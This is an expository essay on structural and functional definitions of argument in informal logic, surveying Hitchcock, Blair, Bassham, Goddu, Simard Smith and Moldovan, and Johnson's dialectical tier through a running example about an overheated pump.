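# Structural and functional definitions of argument, and what they mean for the reasoning text of language models

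## What makes a set of statements an argument

An argument, as logicians use the word, consists of a statement (the conclusion) and one or more other statements (the premises) that someone offers to support it. Most philosophers who study everyday reasoning start from something like this definition, but disagree about whether it also has to mention what arguments are for. The answer affects how to classify a good deal of ordinary text and the steps and reasons that language models, the programs behind chatbots, write out for their answers.

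Take an invented sentence: "The pump was shut off because its temperature passed 90 degrees." Four people hear it.

The sentence "The pump is off because its temperature went past 90 degrees" can be an argument, an explanation, a justification or an instruction, depending on what the listener already knows and wants to find out. A listener in the control room sees the pump's status lamp still glowing green and doubts that the pump is off. For her the sentence is an argument, with the temperature as evidence: pumps like this one don't stay on past 90 degrees, so this one is off. A listener standing next to the pump can hear that it has stopped and wonders why. For him the sentence is an explanation, because it gives the cause. A supervisor already knows that the pump ran hot and that the operator stopped it, and she asks whether he was right to do so. For her the sentence is a justification,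 because the temperature is a reason for stopping the pump. A trainee wants to know how to operate pumps in general, and learns from the sentence to shut them off at 90 degrees. For him it is an instruction.

The wording is the same each time, so the difference must come from what the listener already accepts and what the speaker is trying to do for them. These differences matter if the gauge was faulty and the pump never got hotter than 70. The doubter then loses her reason for believing that the pump is off, though it may still be off. The man beside the pump has a false belief about the cause, since a bad reading stopped it, not heat. The supervisor may well still approve, because the operator went by the only gauge he had. The trainee loses nothing, because the limit is still 90.

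The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* says it is generally accepted that the same line of reasoning can work as an argument in one conversation and as an explanation in another. The word "because" doesn't settle which it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* includes a newspaper sentence saying, in effect, that small businesses are important because they create opportunities and satisfying jobs. There "because" introduces a premise, whereas in the example of the man beside the pump it introduces a cause.

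### Quarrels, implications and inferences

English also uses "argument" for a quarrel, in which neither side needs to give reasons. The philosopher David Hitchcock points out in *The Concept of an Argument* that other languages have separate words for the two senses. In French, to quarrel is *disputer* and to give reasons for or against something is *argumenter*. The rest of this report concerns only the reason-giving sense. Formal logicians use a less demanding sense, in which any list of statements with one marked as the conclusion is an argument, whether or not anyone offers the others as reasons for believing it.

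An argument also differs from an implication. Someone who asserts that P implies Q has not offered P as a reason for Q, and need not believe either of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that frogs being mammals implies that frogs are not reptiles. It would be odd to offer the first claim as a reason for the second, since frogs aren't mammals. Similarly, an engineer can write in a manual that if the temperature passes 90, the pump is off, even while the pump in front of her is cold and running, because she is not asserting that the temperature has passed 90 or that the pump is off. It becomes an argument when someone adds that the temperature has passed 90 and concludes that the pump is off.

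The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inference as a "movement of mind" in which a person comes to believe Q because she believes P and also believes that the truth of P justifies believing Q. An operator who reads 93 on the gauge and thinks "that one's off, then" has made an inference without presenting an argument to anyone.

The reasons a person offers an audience may also differ from the reasons she inferred from, because different audiences call for different strategies, as Christopher Tindale observes in *Informal Logic and the Nature of Argument*. Suppose the operator concluded from the silence in the hall that the pump was off. His supervisor is on the telephone and can't hear the silence, so the operator cites the temperature log instead. His argument may be good even though it isn't how he came to believe its conclusion.

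### Premises, conclusions and what holds them together

Premise and conclusion are roles a statement can have in an argument. A speaker might offer "the temperature passed 90 degrees" as a premise to someone who doubts his conclusion. If she asks how he knows, and he answers that the gauge shows 93, the same statement becomes the conclusion of another argument.

An argument is *valid* when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. For example, "Every pump that passes 90 degrees shuts off; this pump passed 90; so this pump shut off" is valid. A valid argument can have a false premise, as in "All frogs are mammals, no mammals are reptiles, so no frogs are reptiles." Logicians call a valid argument with true premises *sound*. The pump sentence is not valid as it stands, since a pump can overheat and keep running. It becomes valid if we add the general premise that every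 pump that passes 90 degrees shuts off, which the speaker presumably took for granted.

Many good arguments are *inductively strong*, meaning that if their premises were true, their conclusions would probably be true but could still be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: 97% of the Republicans in a town voted for one candidate, and Jones is a Republican in that town, so Jones voted for that candidate.

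Adding a premise can weaken an inductively strong argument, but it cannot make a valid argument invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls this property of valid arguments monotonicity. If we learn that Jones spent election day unconscious in hospital, the argument about his vote no longer supports its conclusion, even though both of its premises are still true. If we learn that some pump's cut-out switch was stuck, the pump argument remains valid, but we have to give up the premise that *every* pump past 90 shuts off.

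Philosophers also disagree about what premises and conclusions are. One candidate is the *proposition*, which is what a sentence expresses and is true or false. "The pump is off" and "La pompe est arrêtée" express the same proposition. Another candidate is the *speech act*, which is what someone does in uttering a sentence, such as asserting, supposing, asking, promising or apologising.

Hitchcock favours defining arguments in terms of speech acts. In his example, one speaker says "suppose there is life on other planets" and concludes that it makes sense to look for it. Another asserts that there is life on other planets and draws the same conclusion. Both premises express the same proposition, but the speaker who asserts it has more to justify than the speaker who only supposes it. An account in terms of propositions alone misses this difference, which matters when we assess the two arguments.

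The choice also determines whether "the temperature has passed 90, so shut the pump off" is an argument as it stands. Hitchcock would count it as one. He holds that a premise must be an act that commits the speaker, perhaps tentatively, to something being so ("What time is it? Therefore, you must go home" is nonsense), but that a conclusion can be any kind of act, such as a proposal to cancel the picnic because thundershowers are forecast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes arguments to consist of propositions, which excludes imperatives because they are neither true nor false. Hitchcock's version fits ordinary talk better, since so many arguments end in a command or proposal. The difference matters little, though, because a defender of propositions can usually rewrite the order as "you should shut the pump off."

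### Arguing and the argument

Another ambiguity, which has caused more trouble, is that "argument" can mean either an activity or what people put forward in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reserves "argumentation" for the activity and "argument" for its product. Argumentation is the exchange of reasons that begins when someone makes a claim and is asked to support it, or judges that it needs support. This exchange can be heated or involve a whole committee, but only its product can be valid or sound. If the doubter in the control room asks how the speaker knows, he cites the temperature, and she objects that the gauge is old, all of that is argumentation. The argument is the premise about the temperature together with the conclusion that the pump is off, and a colleague who missed the exchange could assess it later from a written note.

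Goddu (2011), in *Is ‘argument’ subject to the product/process ambiguity?*, accepts that the word "argument" can mean either an activity or an object, but denies that the object is a product of the activity.

Goddu makes his case by considering what an argument might consist of. If arguments consist of propositions, they are abstract, and nobody produces them. Grouping propositions into premises and a conclusion doesn't qualify as the product of arguing either, because people can do it without arguing. In Goddu's example, Sally asks Roy for an argument made up entirely of statements of the form "some things are so-and-so". Roy replies that some arguments consist solely of such statements, so some arguments consist solely of such statements. He has given her an argument without arguing for anything, since Sally had no doubts on the matter and he wasn't trying to convince her. Besides, most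 people know roughly what their argument is before they speak. If arguments consist of speech acts, those acts are the arguing itself and can't also be its result.

Simard-Smith and Moldovan go further and contend that no sense of "argument" refers to a kind of speech act. Hitchcock disagrees with them about what arguments consist of, but he too allows for arguments that nobody has used or even thought of.

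Goddu seems right about the word "product", at least as a general description. But his objection doesn't affect the more useful distinction between an activity that takes place among people and a thing with premises and a conclusion that one can examine apart from those people. Tindale, in *Informal Logic and the Nature of Argument*, objects that traditional accounts treat an argument as a static object, cut off from the situation it came from. The pump sentence gives him some support, because a reader can't tell from its eleven words whether the speaker was answering a doubter or a trainee.

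### How the definition became a live question

For a long time, university logic was mostly formal logic, the study of valid patterns in artificial languages, so people had little reason to worry about what makes a set of statements an argument. In 1954 the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the phrase "informal logic" for something that could deal with looser arguments, but he never developed it.

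In North America the subject grew out of teaching. During the Vietnam War protests of the 1960s, students wanted courses that dealt with current issues. Trudy Govier recounts in *Rigor and Reality* that several students asked the logician Howard Kahane how the tools of logic could be applied to the speeches of Spiro Agnew, the American vice president. Kahane realised that formal logic was of little use for analysing them. His 1971 textbook, *Logic and Contemporary Rhetoric*, covered fallacies instead (bad arguments that look like good ones), with examples from newspapers, advertisements and political campaigns.

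The University of Windsor in Ontario had hired Ralph Johnson to teach formal logic, among other things. He chose Kahane's book for a new course called "Applied Logic". Enrolment doubled in the second year, and he needed help. In *Pioneering Informal Logic and Argumentation Studies*, Anthony Blair recalls agreeing to teach a section if Johnson would tutor him, since he had studied only formal logic. They spent evenings and weekends searching Canadian newspapers for usable examples. Their own textbook, *Logical Self-Defense*, came out in 1977, after the publisher's first two referees had recommended against it.

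In June 1978, Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair held the first symposium on informal logic, at Windsor. In the preface to its proceedings, they noted that courses were springing up across the continent despite "a paucity of broadly-focused theory". Johnson later attributed the informal logic movement partly to "dissatisfaction with formal logic as the vehicle for teaching skill in argument evaluation", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

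These classrooms needed a definition because a newspaper column doesn't label its premises and conclusion the way a formal logic exercise does. Before assessing a column, a student has to decide whether the writer is arguing at all and, if so, which sentences belong to the argument. If she gets this wrong, she may fault an explanation for failing to prove something its readers never doubted.

Blair and Johnson found advertisements even harder to analyze, and came to think that the arguments in them often serve mainly to mask other devices that do the actual persuading. The standard vocabulary was also hard to apply to such everyday material. On the usual view, whether to test an argument for validity or for inductive strength depends on which the arguer was aiming at, and this is seldom clear in a letter to the editor. Kahane had avoided the problem by calling an argument valid whenever its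 premises, if true, gave good or sufficient grounds for the conclusion. Blair says he and Johnson liked the definition for that reason.

This work has produced two definitions of argument. Under the structural definition, which underlies Govier's *Pursuing Reason*, a set of statements is an argument when someone offers some of them in support of another, the conclusion. Under the functional definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry labels "pragmatic", the set is an argument only when someone does this to persuade an audience rationally that the conclusion is true, with reasons rather than threats or tricks.

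Blair himself, in *Argument and Its Uses*, says persuasion should not be part of the concept of argument, because it is only one use of arguments among others. Under both definitions, what the speaker told the doubter in the control room is an argument. They differ on whether it is still an argument when an engineer works through the same premise and conclusion in a private notebook, with nobody to convince.

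## Defining argument by premises, conclusion and support

A structural definition mentions only premises, a conclusion and the support between them, so it can count the pump argument as an argument even when an engineer works through it in a private notebook and isn't trying to convince anybody. But "support" is ambiguous, because it could mean that someone thinks the premises support the conclusion or that they really do. Someone who reasons badly may think the premises support the conclusion when they don't.

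### Support as the reasoner sees it

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, propositions P1 to Pn and a further proposition C are an argument if and only if some reasoner R puts forward P1 to Pn as reasons in support of C. They are an argument because R intends to use some of them as support for another, not because of their grammar or meaning.

The entry then suggests conditions R must meet to be doing this. First, the premises must be her own reasons for believing C, and she must think she is justified in believing them. This rules out most "if" statements, such as the line in the engineer's manual, because a person can assert one without believing either half.

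R must also believe that the premises make C more probable than not. In the entry's example, a doctor attributes a man's paresis (a muscular weakness) to the syphilis he had ten years earlier, while admitting that few syphilis patients get paresis. Since she can't believe that syphilis makes paresis more probable than not, she is explaining his condition rather than arguing that he has it.

R must also think that her reasons for the premises don't include C itself. "Bill will be at the party, because Bill will be at the party" fails this condition and at most expresses confidence. If R wrongly thinks that her premise is independent of her conclusion, she has still given an argument, but a circular one. She must also believe that the premises are relevant to establishing C. Any statement entails that the earth either is or isn't the third planet from the sun, but nobody would cite Obama's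 presidency as a reason to believe it.

All of these conditions concern what R believes, so she can give an argument even if all of those beliefs are false. Someone who concludes from a horoscope that the pump is off has given an argument, though a bad one.

Even so, the conditions look too strict. The operator in the earlier example knew from the silence in the hall that the pump was off, but cited the temperature log to a supervisor on the telephone. The log was not his reason for believing that the pump was off. Read literally, the condition on belief implies that he gave her no argument, even though she has a premise and a conclusion and can check whether one supports the other. The condition on probability also seems to exclude modest reasons, as when an engineer offers a warm casing as a slight reason to think that the pump overheated, without claiming that it probably did.

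### Support that has to be real

In *Argument and Its Uses*, Blair defines an argument as a set of propositions in which all but one are a reason for the remaining one, meaning that they support it to some degree. The definition does not mention the reasoner's beliefs. The warm casing example easily meets it. Blair uses "proposition" broadly, so that there can be arguments for attitudes, emotions and decisions as well as for beliefs. He avoids the word "claim" because a claim is something a speaker asserts to other people and must defend if challenged, which would tie the definition to persuasion.

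Blair treats what counts as support as a question for epistemology, the theory of when beliefs and attitudes are justified. He sketches some possibilities, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term "warrant" for the rule that licenses the step from premises to conclusion. Some warrants make it inconsistent to accept the premises and reject the conclusion, while others support the conclusion as a prediction or as the best explanation of the premises. An operator who hears nothing from the hall and concludes that the pump is off relies on an explanatory warrant, since a stopped pump would best explain the silence.

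But Blair's definition requires the support to exist, whatever the speaker thinks. Bassham (2010), in *Should “Argument” Be Defined Without Reference To Use?*, finds this requirement bizarre. He imagines a racist detective who concludes that Sturdley very likely robbed a bank. Six eyewitnesses saw him do it, a camera filmed him, and the loot was in his apartment in a bag with his fingerprints on it. The detective adds that Sturdley is a "South Pedran" and that South Pedrans are lazy, ignorant slobs. Because this added premise doesn't support the conclusion, it is false that all the statements but one are a reason for the last. Bassham concludes that the passage is not an argument by Blair's definition, though it clearly is one.

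A defender of Blair could answer that the witnesses, the film and the fingerprints are a reason by themselves, so the passage contains an argument to which the detective has added some prejudice. This answer doesn't cover someone whose premises are *all* irrelevant, but Blair has a reply for that case. He distinguishes an argument from *someone's* argument, which is whatever that person takes or offers as support for a proposition. We speak the same way about excuses when we say that a man's excuse for missing a meeting is no excuse at all. A person whose premises have no bearing on her conclusion has offered "her argument", but she is mistaken in thinking that it is an argument. If her premises give even very weak support, she does have an argument, though a very weak one.

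The comparison with excuses is fair as a point about English, but Blair's definition creates a difficulty for the student with a newspaper column. She has to work out whether the writer is arguing before she can assess the argument. Under Blair's definition she can't do the first without the second, because if the premises are irrelevant there is no argument. Bassham notes that logic textbooks ask whether an argument's premises are relevant, which is pointless if the answer is always yes. Relevance can also be hard to judge. He gives the example of someone who reasons that if God exists, there are objective moral values, that God doesn't exist, and that there are therefore no such values. This is invalid, and philosophers disagree about whether God has anything to do with objective morality. They would therefore have to disagree about whether it is an argument, when most of them would call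 it a bad one.

Blair could tell the student to look for people's arguments first and then ask which of them are arguments. That works, but the phrase "someone's argument" then serves most of the purposes for which people want the word "argument".

Bassham has another objection, which seems more serious. Under American law the president is the commander-in-chief, so "Obama is President" and "Obama is commander-in-chief" each support the other. If someone says, "Obama is President, so he's commander-in-chief," a beginner who thinks that "so" introduces a premise will take the first statement to be the conclusion. He has misread the sentence, but Blair's definition seems to make him right, because the second statement also supports the first, and nothing in a set of propositions marks which one is the conclusion.

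### Reasons, a target and an indicator

Hitchcock defines a *simple argument* as one or more reasons, a "target" at which they are directed, and an indicator of whether they count for or against that target.

Hitchcock prefers "target" to "conclusion" because people also argue against things. In the eleventh century, the monk Gaunilo objected that the reasoning in Anselm's ontological argument for the existence of God would also prove the existence of a perfect island. One could recast this as support for the statement that Anselm's argument fails, but Hitchcock thinks that would be needlessly subtle. The indicator is necessary because people can use the same reason to argue for or against the same target. Some cite self-determination as a reason for legalising voluntary euthanasia. Others cite it as a reason against, and one writer Hitchcock mentions worries that appeals to self-determination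 would put pressure on people who only want to live out their lives.

Formally, a simple argument is a triple consisting of a set of reasons, "for" or "against", and the target. Hitchcock treats the reasons and the target as types of speech act rather than particular utterances, so that two people can use the same argument and an argument can go unstated. He had earlier defined an argument as a complex speech act, but dropped that definition after Goddu (2009) raised several problems with it.

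Longer arguments come from joining simple ones. Here is a two-step version of the pump argument. Start with:

A = ({the temperature passed 90; every pump that passes 90 shuts off}, for, the pump is off)

Someone asks how we know about the temperature, so we add:

B = ({the gauge shows 93}, for, the temperature passed 90)

Hitchcock's clause for *chaining* lets us add a simple argument to an existing one, provided that its target is a reason in the existing argument, that this reason isn't already a target there, and that its indicator is "for". B meets these requirements because "the temperature passed 90" is a reason in A, nothing in A is aimed at it, and B supports it. So the set {A, B} is also an argument, running from the gauge to the temperature and from there to the pump. We could then support "the gauge shows 93" with a statement about a photograph of the dial, and support that statement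 in turn. Hitchcock compares this with defining an ancestor as a parent, or a parent of an ancestor, which covers grandparents, great-grandparents and so on without listing them.

Suppose the casing was also too hot to touch. We can't add this to the same argument as a separate line of support for "the temperature passed 90", because B already has that statement as its target, and Hitchcock counts separate lines of support for the same statement as separate arguments. We can put the gauge reading and the hot casing together in B's set of reasons, but this loses the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's distinction between *linked* and *convergent* premises. Linked premises support the conclusion only jointly, as the temperature and the general rule do in A, while convergent premises each support it independently, as the gauge and the casing do. Hitchcock's triple represents both pairs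 in the same way, as sets with two members.

B's indicator must be "for", which keeps objections out of the chain. If a colleague says that the gauge is old, she has an argument against the temperature claim, but it isn't part of {A, B}. Hitchcock argues that we can't always support a premise by arguing against its opposite, because many speech acts don't have a single opposite. Someone who disagrees with "it probably passed 90" might think that it definitely did, that it probably didn't, or that it definitely didn't.

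The other way to build longer arguments is *embedding*, which deals with suppositions. "Suppose the pump is still running. Then we would hear it in the hall. But the hall is silent, so the pump is off." The first two sentences form an argument of their own:

D = ({suppose the pump is still running}, for, we would hear it in the hall)

Embedding allows D to appear among the reasons of a larger argument:

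({D; the hall is silent}, for, the pump is off)

The speaker uses what would follow if the pump were running, without asserting that it is. Under a last clause, nothing is an argument unless these rules produce it.

Hitchcock's definition lets in almost anything. "Frogs are mammals" as a reason for cancelling the picnic fits the triple, and Hitchcock accepts that his definition covers "the craziest combinations that one can imagine". Blair's definition excludes arguments with no real support, whereas Hitchcock's leaves quality to those who assess arguments. It seems better to keep definition and assessment separate in this way, but we can't tell from an abstract triple what makes one of these combinations an argument that somebody has actually given.

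### Adducing

Hitchcock's answer is an act he calls *adducing*, which means putting reasons forward, or entertaining them in thought, as support for a target or opposition to it. The person adducing the reasons thinks that, if true or otherwise acceptable, they give grounds for accepting or rejecting the target. She normally also assumes that her listener hadn't already seen the connection.

The adducer must supply either the reasons or the target, though not necessarily both, and she must express the indicator. Suppose an operator reads "93" off the gauge, and a colleague says, "So the pump's off." The operator has concluded nothing from his reading. The colleague is the adducer because she claims, with the indicator "so", that his reading supports her conclusion. If someone instead objects that the gauge is old, the objector is the adducer and supplies a reason against the operator's statement,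 which is the target. If one person had to supply every part, neither exchange would contain an argument.

The engineer with the notebook also adduces, because entertaining counts as adducing just as putting forward does. Goddu (2018), in *Against the Intentional Definition of Argument*, objects to this part of the account. According to Hitchcock, Goddu argues that a person can have an argument in mind without supposing that its reasons support its target, for example while wondering whether they do. Hitchcock replies that this person is thinking of it as an argument that someone could adduce. His reply preserves the definition but weakens it, since a sufficiently confused person could adduce any combination of reasons and target.

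### Explanations and tentative arguments

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records two complaints about structural definitions. One is that they are too weak, because they count some explanations as arguments. Suppose someone asks why a piece of metal expanded and is told that it was heated and that all metals expand when heated. The answer explains the expansion, which nobody doubts. But the two statements also support the conclusion that the metal expanded, and the speaker may well intend them to, since they show that the expansion was to be expected.

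The condition on probability excluded the doctor's explanation because syphilis seldom causes paresis, but it doesn't exclude this one, because heating metal always makes it expand. The condition therefore makes an explanation look more like an argument when the cause produces its effect more reliably, which is an odd way to separate explanations from arguments.

No reading of the condition on belief seems to exclude the metal example while keeping the operator who cited the temperature log. A strict reading excludes the metal example, because the speaker's belief that the metal expanded presumably comes from seeing it, not from the general law, but that reading also excludes the operator.

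Blair's definition has the same problem in a simpler form. Bassham offers the example "The streets are wet because it rained." Rain is some reason to believe that the streets are wet, so anyone who notices this can call the sentence an argument, whatever the speaker meant. The definition also counts some illustrations as arguments, such as a remark that the Cascade range has majestic peaks, followed by the names of two that rise above 11,000 feet. Bassham thinks neither example has a conclusion, because neither speaker intends to support one. This explanation is more convincing for the wet streets than for the metal example, whose speaker may have intended to support a conclusion.

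A structuralist can also accept that explanations count as arguments. Stephen Thomas, who wrote a 1986 textbook on practical reasoning, argued that all of them do. Better tests may be able to separate the two, but the three structural definitions do not do so cleanly.

The other complaint is that structural definitions are too strong. Suppose Kelly maintains that no explanation is an argument. A friend who doesn't know whether to agree suggests that her reason may be that arguments, unlike explanations, primarily serve to persuade, but he isn't sure they do and says the question needs investigating. He asserts neither the reason nor Kelly's thesis, so under the encyclopedia's schema he has put nothing forward and there is no argument. Many philosophers would say that he has constructed an *exploratory* argument, which investigates a claim by looking for possible reasons for it. Blair, too,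 lists inquiry among the uses of arguments.

This complaint applies mainly to the conditions on R's beliefs. Blair's definition doesn't require anyone to assert anything, and Hitchcock allows both reasons that someone only supposes and arguments that someone only considers. The entry suggests repairing its schema either by loosening the notion of support so that the friend's tentative suggestion qualifies, or by dropping that notion and requiring only that a reasoner offer some propositions as reasons for another.

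Goodman (2018), in *On Defining 'Argument'*, argues that every definition of "argument" in the logical sense either covers the wrong cases or is ambiguous in a way that causes problems. The definitions in this section give his claim some support. The encyclopedia's schema, with its conditions, excludes the friend's tentative argument, Blair's definition excludes hopeless arguments, and Hitchcock's triple excludes almost nothing.

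### Whether an argument needs an arguer

Bassham's main objection to Blair's account of argument is that it leaves out the arguer. Blair writes that whether a set of propositions is an argument is a judgement that someone makes. Bassham takes this to mean that an argument exists once some propositions support another and somebody recognises that they do.

Bassham imagines a room full of monkeys with strips of paper, each bearing a statement about fruit. One monkey lays three strips in a row: "All apples are fruits", "No vegetables are fruits", "No apples are vegetables". A researcher sees them and exclaims that the monkey has created a valid argument. Bassham disagrees, because nobody has set out a claim and defended it with reasons. He says the same of a logic instructor who writes on the board that if the moon is made of green cheese, he is a monkey's uncle, that the moon is made of green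 cheese, and that he is therefore a monkey's uncle. The instructor is showing the class what a valid argument looks like, not defending its conclusion.

Bassham doesn't deny that such sets of propositions exist or that logicians should study them. He calls them merely possible arguments, which become actual when an intelligent agent offers or affirms them. So he thinks a definition of argument has to mention the intentional use of reasons to support a conclusion, but need not mention persuasion.

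The monkey is an easier case for Bassham than the instructor. Most students in that classroom would say there is an argument on the board, and they would be right to call it valid. It resembles the example that Roy gave Sally, which Goddu counts as an argument although Roy wasn't arguing for anything. Bassham would have to call Roy's example a possible argument as well. The dispute is partly about a label, but the label marks a real difference, because an astronomer who asserted the premise about green cheese would have to defend it, while nobody in the classroom does.

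In *What a Real Argument Is*, Hamby (2012) instead counts an argument as real if people use it, or might yet use it, when trying to reach a reasonable judgement about what to believe or do. The argument about green cheese would hardly qualify by this standard, but a neglected argument in an old notebook could be real even before anyone takes it up again.

Philosophers who take arguments to be *abstract objects*, more like numbers or the game of chess than like conversations, disagree about whether arguments need people. A number doesn't need anyone to utter it, but taking arguments to be abstract doesn't necessarily mean disagreeing with Bassham.

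Goddu considers, without adopting, the view that arguments are sets of propositions. On this view, arguments exist whether or not anyone thinks of them, so we discover them, and arguing makes an audience aware of them.

Simard Smith and Moldovan (2011), in *Arguments as Abstract Objects*, hold that arguments are abstract, partly because of how people ordinarily use the word. A speaker who repeats the same consideration five times has given one argument, so we seem to count arguments by their content and not by how often they are stated. They also use a test for ambiguity. If a word has two separate meanings, a sentence that needs both at once sounds wrong, as in "The newspaper fell off the table and fired the editor." But "His argument was valid, but was so loud that the dog ran away" sounds acceptable. They infer that "argument" has a single basic meaning, the abstract one, which context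 can extend to cover a noisy speech. Goddu has objected that an act of arguing might itself be valid, in which case the sentence about the dog is weaker evidence for their view. Simard Smith and Moldovan admit that such tests give only provisional evidence.

On their view, however, these abstract objects begin to exist at some point. Chess isn't a physical thing, since people can play it in many places at once, but somebody had to invent it. Similarly, an argument begins to exist when an agent intends a conclusion to be inferred from certain premises in accordance with some rule. They imagine that Anselm went into metalworking and never thought about proofs of God. All the propositions in his ontological argument would still exist, but the argument would not, unless somebody else had connected them. Even a story that included the same propositions would contain no argument if nobody intended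 an inference.

They therefore agree with Bassham that the monkey made no argument, but they disagree with him about the researcher. On their view, a person can entertain an argument without ever putting it forward, so she need not offer the syllogism to anyone. If she reads the strips and takes the last statement to follow from the others, she has arguably done enough to bring an argument into existence, whereas for Bassham it remains merely possible until someone offers or affirms it. And if an earlier logician had drawn the same inference, the argument already existed and the monkey spelled it out by chance.

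The intended inference also helps to decide when two people have given the same argument. Suppose someone draws five red balls and one white ball from a bag, and concludes that the bag holds more red balls than white. She may be generalising from a sample, or she may think that a mostly red bag best explains the draw. Simard Smith and Moldovan count these as two arguments. Under Hitchcock's triple they are the same argument, because they share the same reasons, indicator and target. But a critic would ask of the first whether six balls are a large enough sample, and of the second whether something else explains the draw better.

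Hitchcock's position on the monkeys falls between Goddu's and Bassham's. He holds that there are arguments nobody will ever think of, so the abstract structure doesn't depend on the monkey or the researcher. But an expressed argument needs someone to adduce it, which the monkey doesn't do. According to Goddu's 2013 commentary, Patterson's *Are arguments abstract objects?* (2013) instead compares arguments with works of music and proposes treating "argument" as an open concept, one without fixed conditions for membership.

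Hitchcock seems right that we can assess an argument nobody has given, since the researcher can check the syllogism for validity without asking who wrote it. But Bassham is right that the strips alone don't amount to an argument, because nothing on them marks the third statement as the conclusion. The researcher supplied the "therefore" herself. It was the obvious choice, since no other choice of conclusion from those three statements gives a valid syllogism. If the monkey had instead laid out "Obama is President" and "Obama is commander-in-chief", either could have been the conclusion, but neither would have been until somebody used the other to support it.

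## Defining argument by its aim of rational persuasion

The functional definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry keeps the structural schema and adds that the reasoner must be trying to persuade an audience rationally. This requirement excludes the logic instructor's lines about green cheese, because he isn't trying to persuade his class that he is a monkey's uncle. It also seems to exclude the engineer working in her private notebook, unless she can be her own audience. Johnson (1997), in *Differences Between Argumentative and Rhetorical Space*, holds that she can, and that people first learn to persuade others and later use the same practice to persuade themselves.

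### What the purpose adds

A structural definition doesn't explain why anyone would put premises and a conclusion together. If the purpose is rational persuasion, people do this because someone who wants another person to accept a claim on the basis of reasons has to supply some. This counts in favour of the functional definition, though not decisively, since someone who only wants to find out whether a claim is true needs reasons too.

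The word "rationally" is meant to exclude threats. Suppose the operator tells the doubter in the control room, "Agree that the pump is off, or you're on nights for a month." She may well agree, but he hasn't argued. Whether the definition excludes his threat depends on what "rational" means. Johnson's book *Manifest Rationality* (2000) describes rationality as a disposition to use, give and act on reasons, and the prospect of a month of night shifts is a reason to do something. Ohler (2004), in *Rational Argumentation and the Dialectical Tier*, notes that Hitchcock wanted a fuller account from Johnson so that threats and trickery would not count as reasons. One could require the reason to bear on whether the pump is off, and not on whether she would benefit from saying so. That seems right, but it brings back the structural definition's notion of support, because the aim of rational persuasion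 doesn't exclude the threat by itself.

Defining argument by its aim of persuasion also brings in the audience. The operator who cited the temperature log to his supervisor by phone was hard to fit into the structural schema, because the log wasn't his own reason. His choice makes sense if he was trying to persuade her. An audience can also object, and Johnson's book gives the most detailed account of what an arguer owes to people who do.

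### Johnson's two tiers

Johnson learned logic from a tradition in which a good argument is a sound one. In *The Dialectical Tier Revisited* (2002), a conference address, he lists what he and his colleagues found missing from this view when they tried to teach it. Real arguments have purposes, and they often rest on premises that nobody knows to be true. Many good arguments aren't valid. There can be good arguments on both sides of a question, and good arguers usually deal with objections. He also had a political motive. He thought rational persuasion had much to offer a deeply divided world in which force was losing its appeal, but that people wouldn't turn to it while logicians held up proof as the ideal.

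He defines an argument as a piece of discourse or text in which the arguer tries to persuade others that a thesis is true by producing reasons that support it. He calls this part the *illative core* ("illative" means relating to inference), a phrase he took from Blair. An argument also has a *dialectical tier*, in which the arguer "discharges his dialectical obligations", chiefly by answering known objections and dealing with rival positions.

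Johnson derives both parts of an argument from its aim. Anyone who wants to persuade by reasons alone has to give reasons, so an argument must have a core. But people argue only where there is some disagreement or doubt, and those who know the subject will know of objections and other positions. If they are rational, they won't and shouldn't be persuaded until the arguer answers these, so an argument must also have a second tier.

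Johnson adds that an argument must both be rational and look rational to everyone involved, which he calls *manifest rationality*. He compares this with the rule that justice must be seen to be done. A judge shouldn't hear a case involving a member of his own family, even if he could rule fairly. In Johnson's view, advertising can look rational without being so, because it can list five reasons for buying a product with no commitment to persuading people rationally.

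Manifest rationality places strict obligations on arguers. Johnson imagines a journal editor who has just received a paper containing an objection to the editor's own position. The editor is about to address an audience that has never heard the objection, and the paper's author won't be there. Johnson says the editor must respond to the objection even though he could persuade the audience without mentioning it, and all the more so if it poses a problem for his position. Arguers must even answer criticisms they know to be misguided, because ignoring them would look irrational.

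Ohler argues that Johnson's derivation doesn't work. If being rational is a matter of giving and using reasons, then a rational argument needs a core, but it is hard to see why it needs a second tier. Answering objections adds reasons, but an argument doesn't become more rational just by containing more of them. She thinks the missing element is the audience, whose actual doubts determine which reasons an arguer needs to add. She seems right, because Johnson's derivation depends on what informed people will have heard and will hold against the conclusion, but his description of rationality doesn't mention them.

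### The pump argument, criterion by criterion

Johnson has separate criteria for the core and the tier. Here is the core of the operator's argument, with its unstated premise filled in:

- The pump's temperature passed 90 degrees.
- Pumps of this kind shut off past 90.
- So the pump is off.

*Ralph Johnson*, McMaster University's notes on the book, lists four criteria for the core, one of which is that each premise must be acceptable. According to the notes, "acceptable" can mean either that people accept something or that it deserves acceptance. They say Johnson combines the two, so the audience has to accept the premise and be rational in doing so. The doubter knows the limit of 90 from the manual. She has no opinion about the temperature until the operator shows her a gauge reading of 93, and then she accepts that premise too. The temperature premise would have failed this criterion if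 she had accepted it only because he sounded confident.

Each premise must also be true. If the gauge is faulty and the pump never got hotter than 70, the temperature premise fails this criterion, even though it was sensible of her to accept it.

The premises must be relevant to the conclusion, as these are, because the cut-out responds to temperature. They must also be sufficient, which Johnson takes to mean that they include enough kinds of evidence and enough evidence of each kind. One gauge reading might be enough on an ordinary day, but when a status lamp is still green, the operator would make a stronger case by also mentioning the silence in the hall.

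The book has three criteria for the dialectical tier: how well the argument deals with standard objections, with alternative positions, and with its own consequences. The doubter objects that the gauge is old, and the operator replies that a technician checked it last month. The alternative position is that the pump is still running, because its lamp is lit. The operator replies that the lamp shows only that the pump has power, and stays lit after the cut-out has tripped. One consequence of his conclusion is that the tank the pump fills should be getting emptier, and he points out that its level has been falling since noon.

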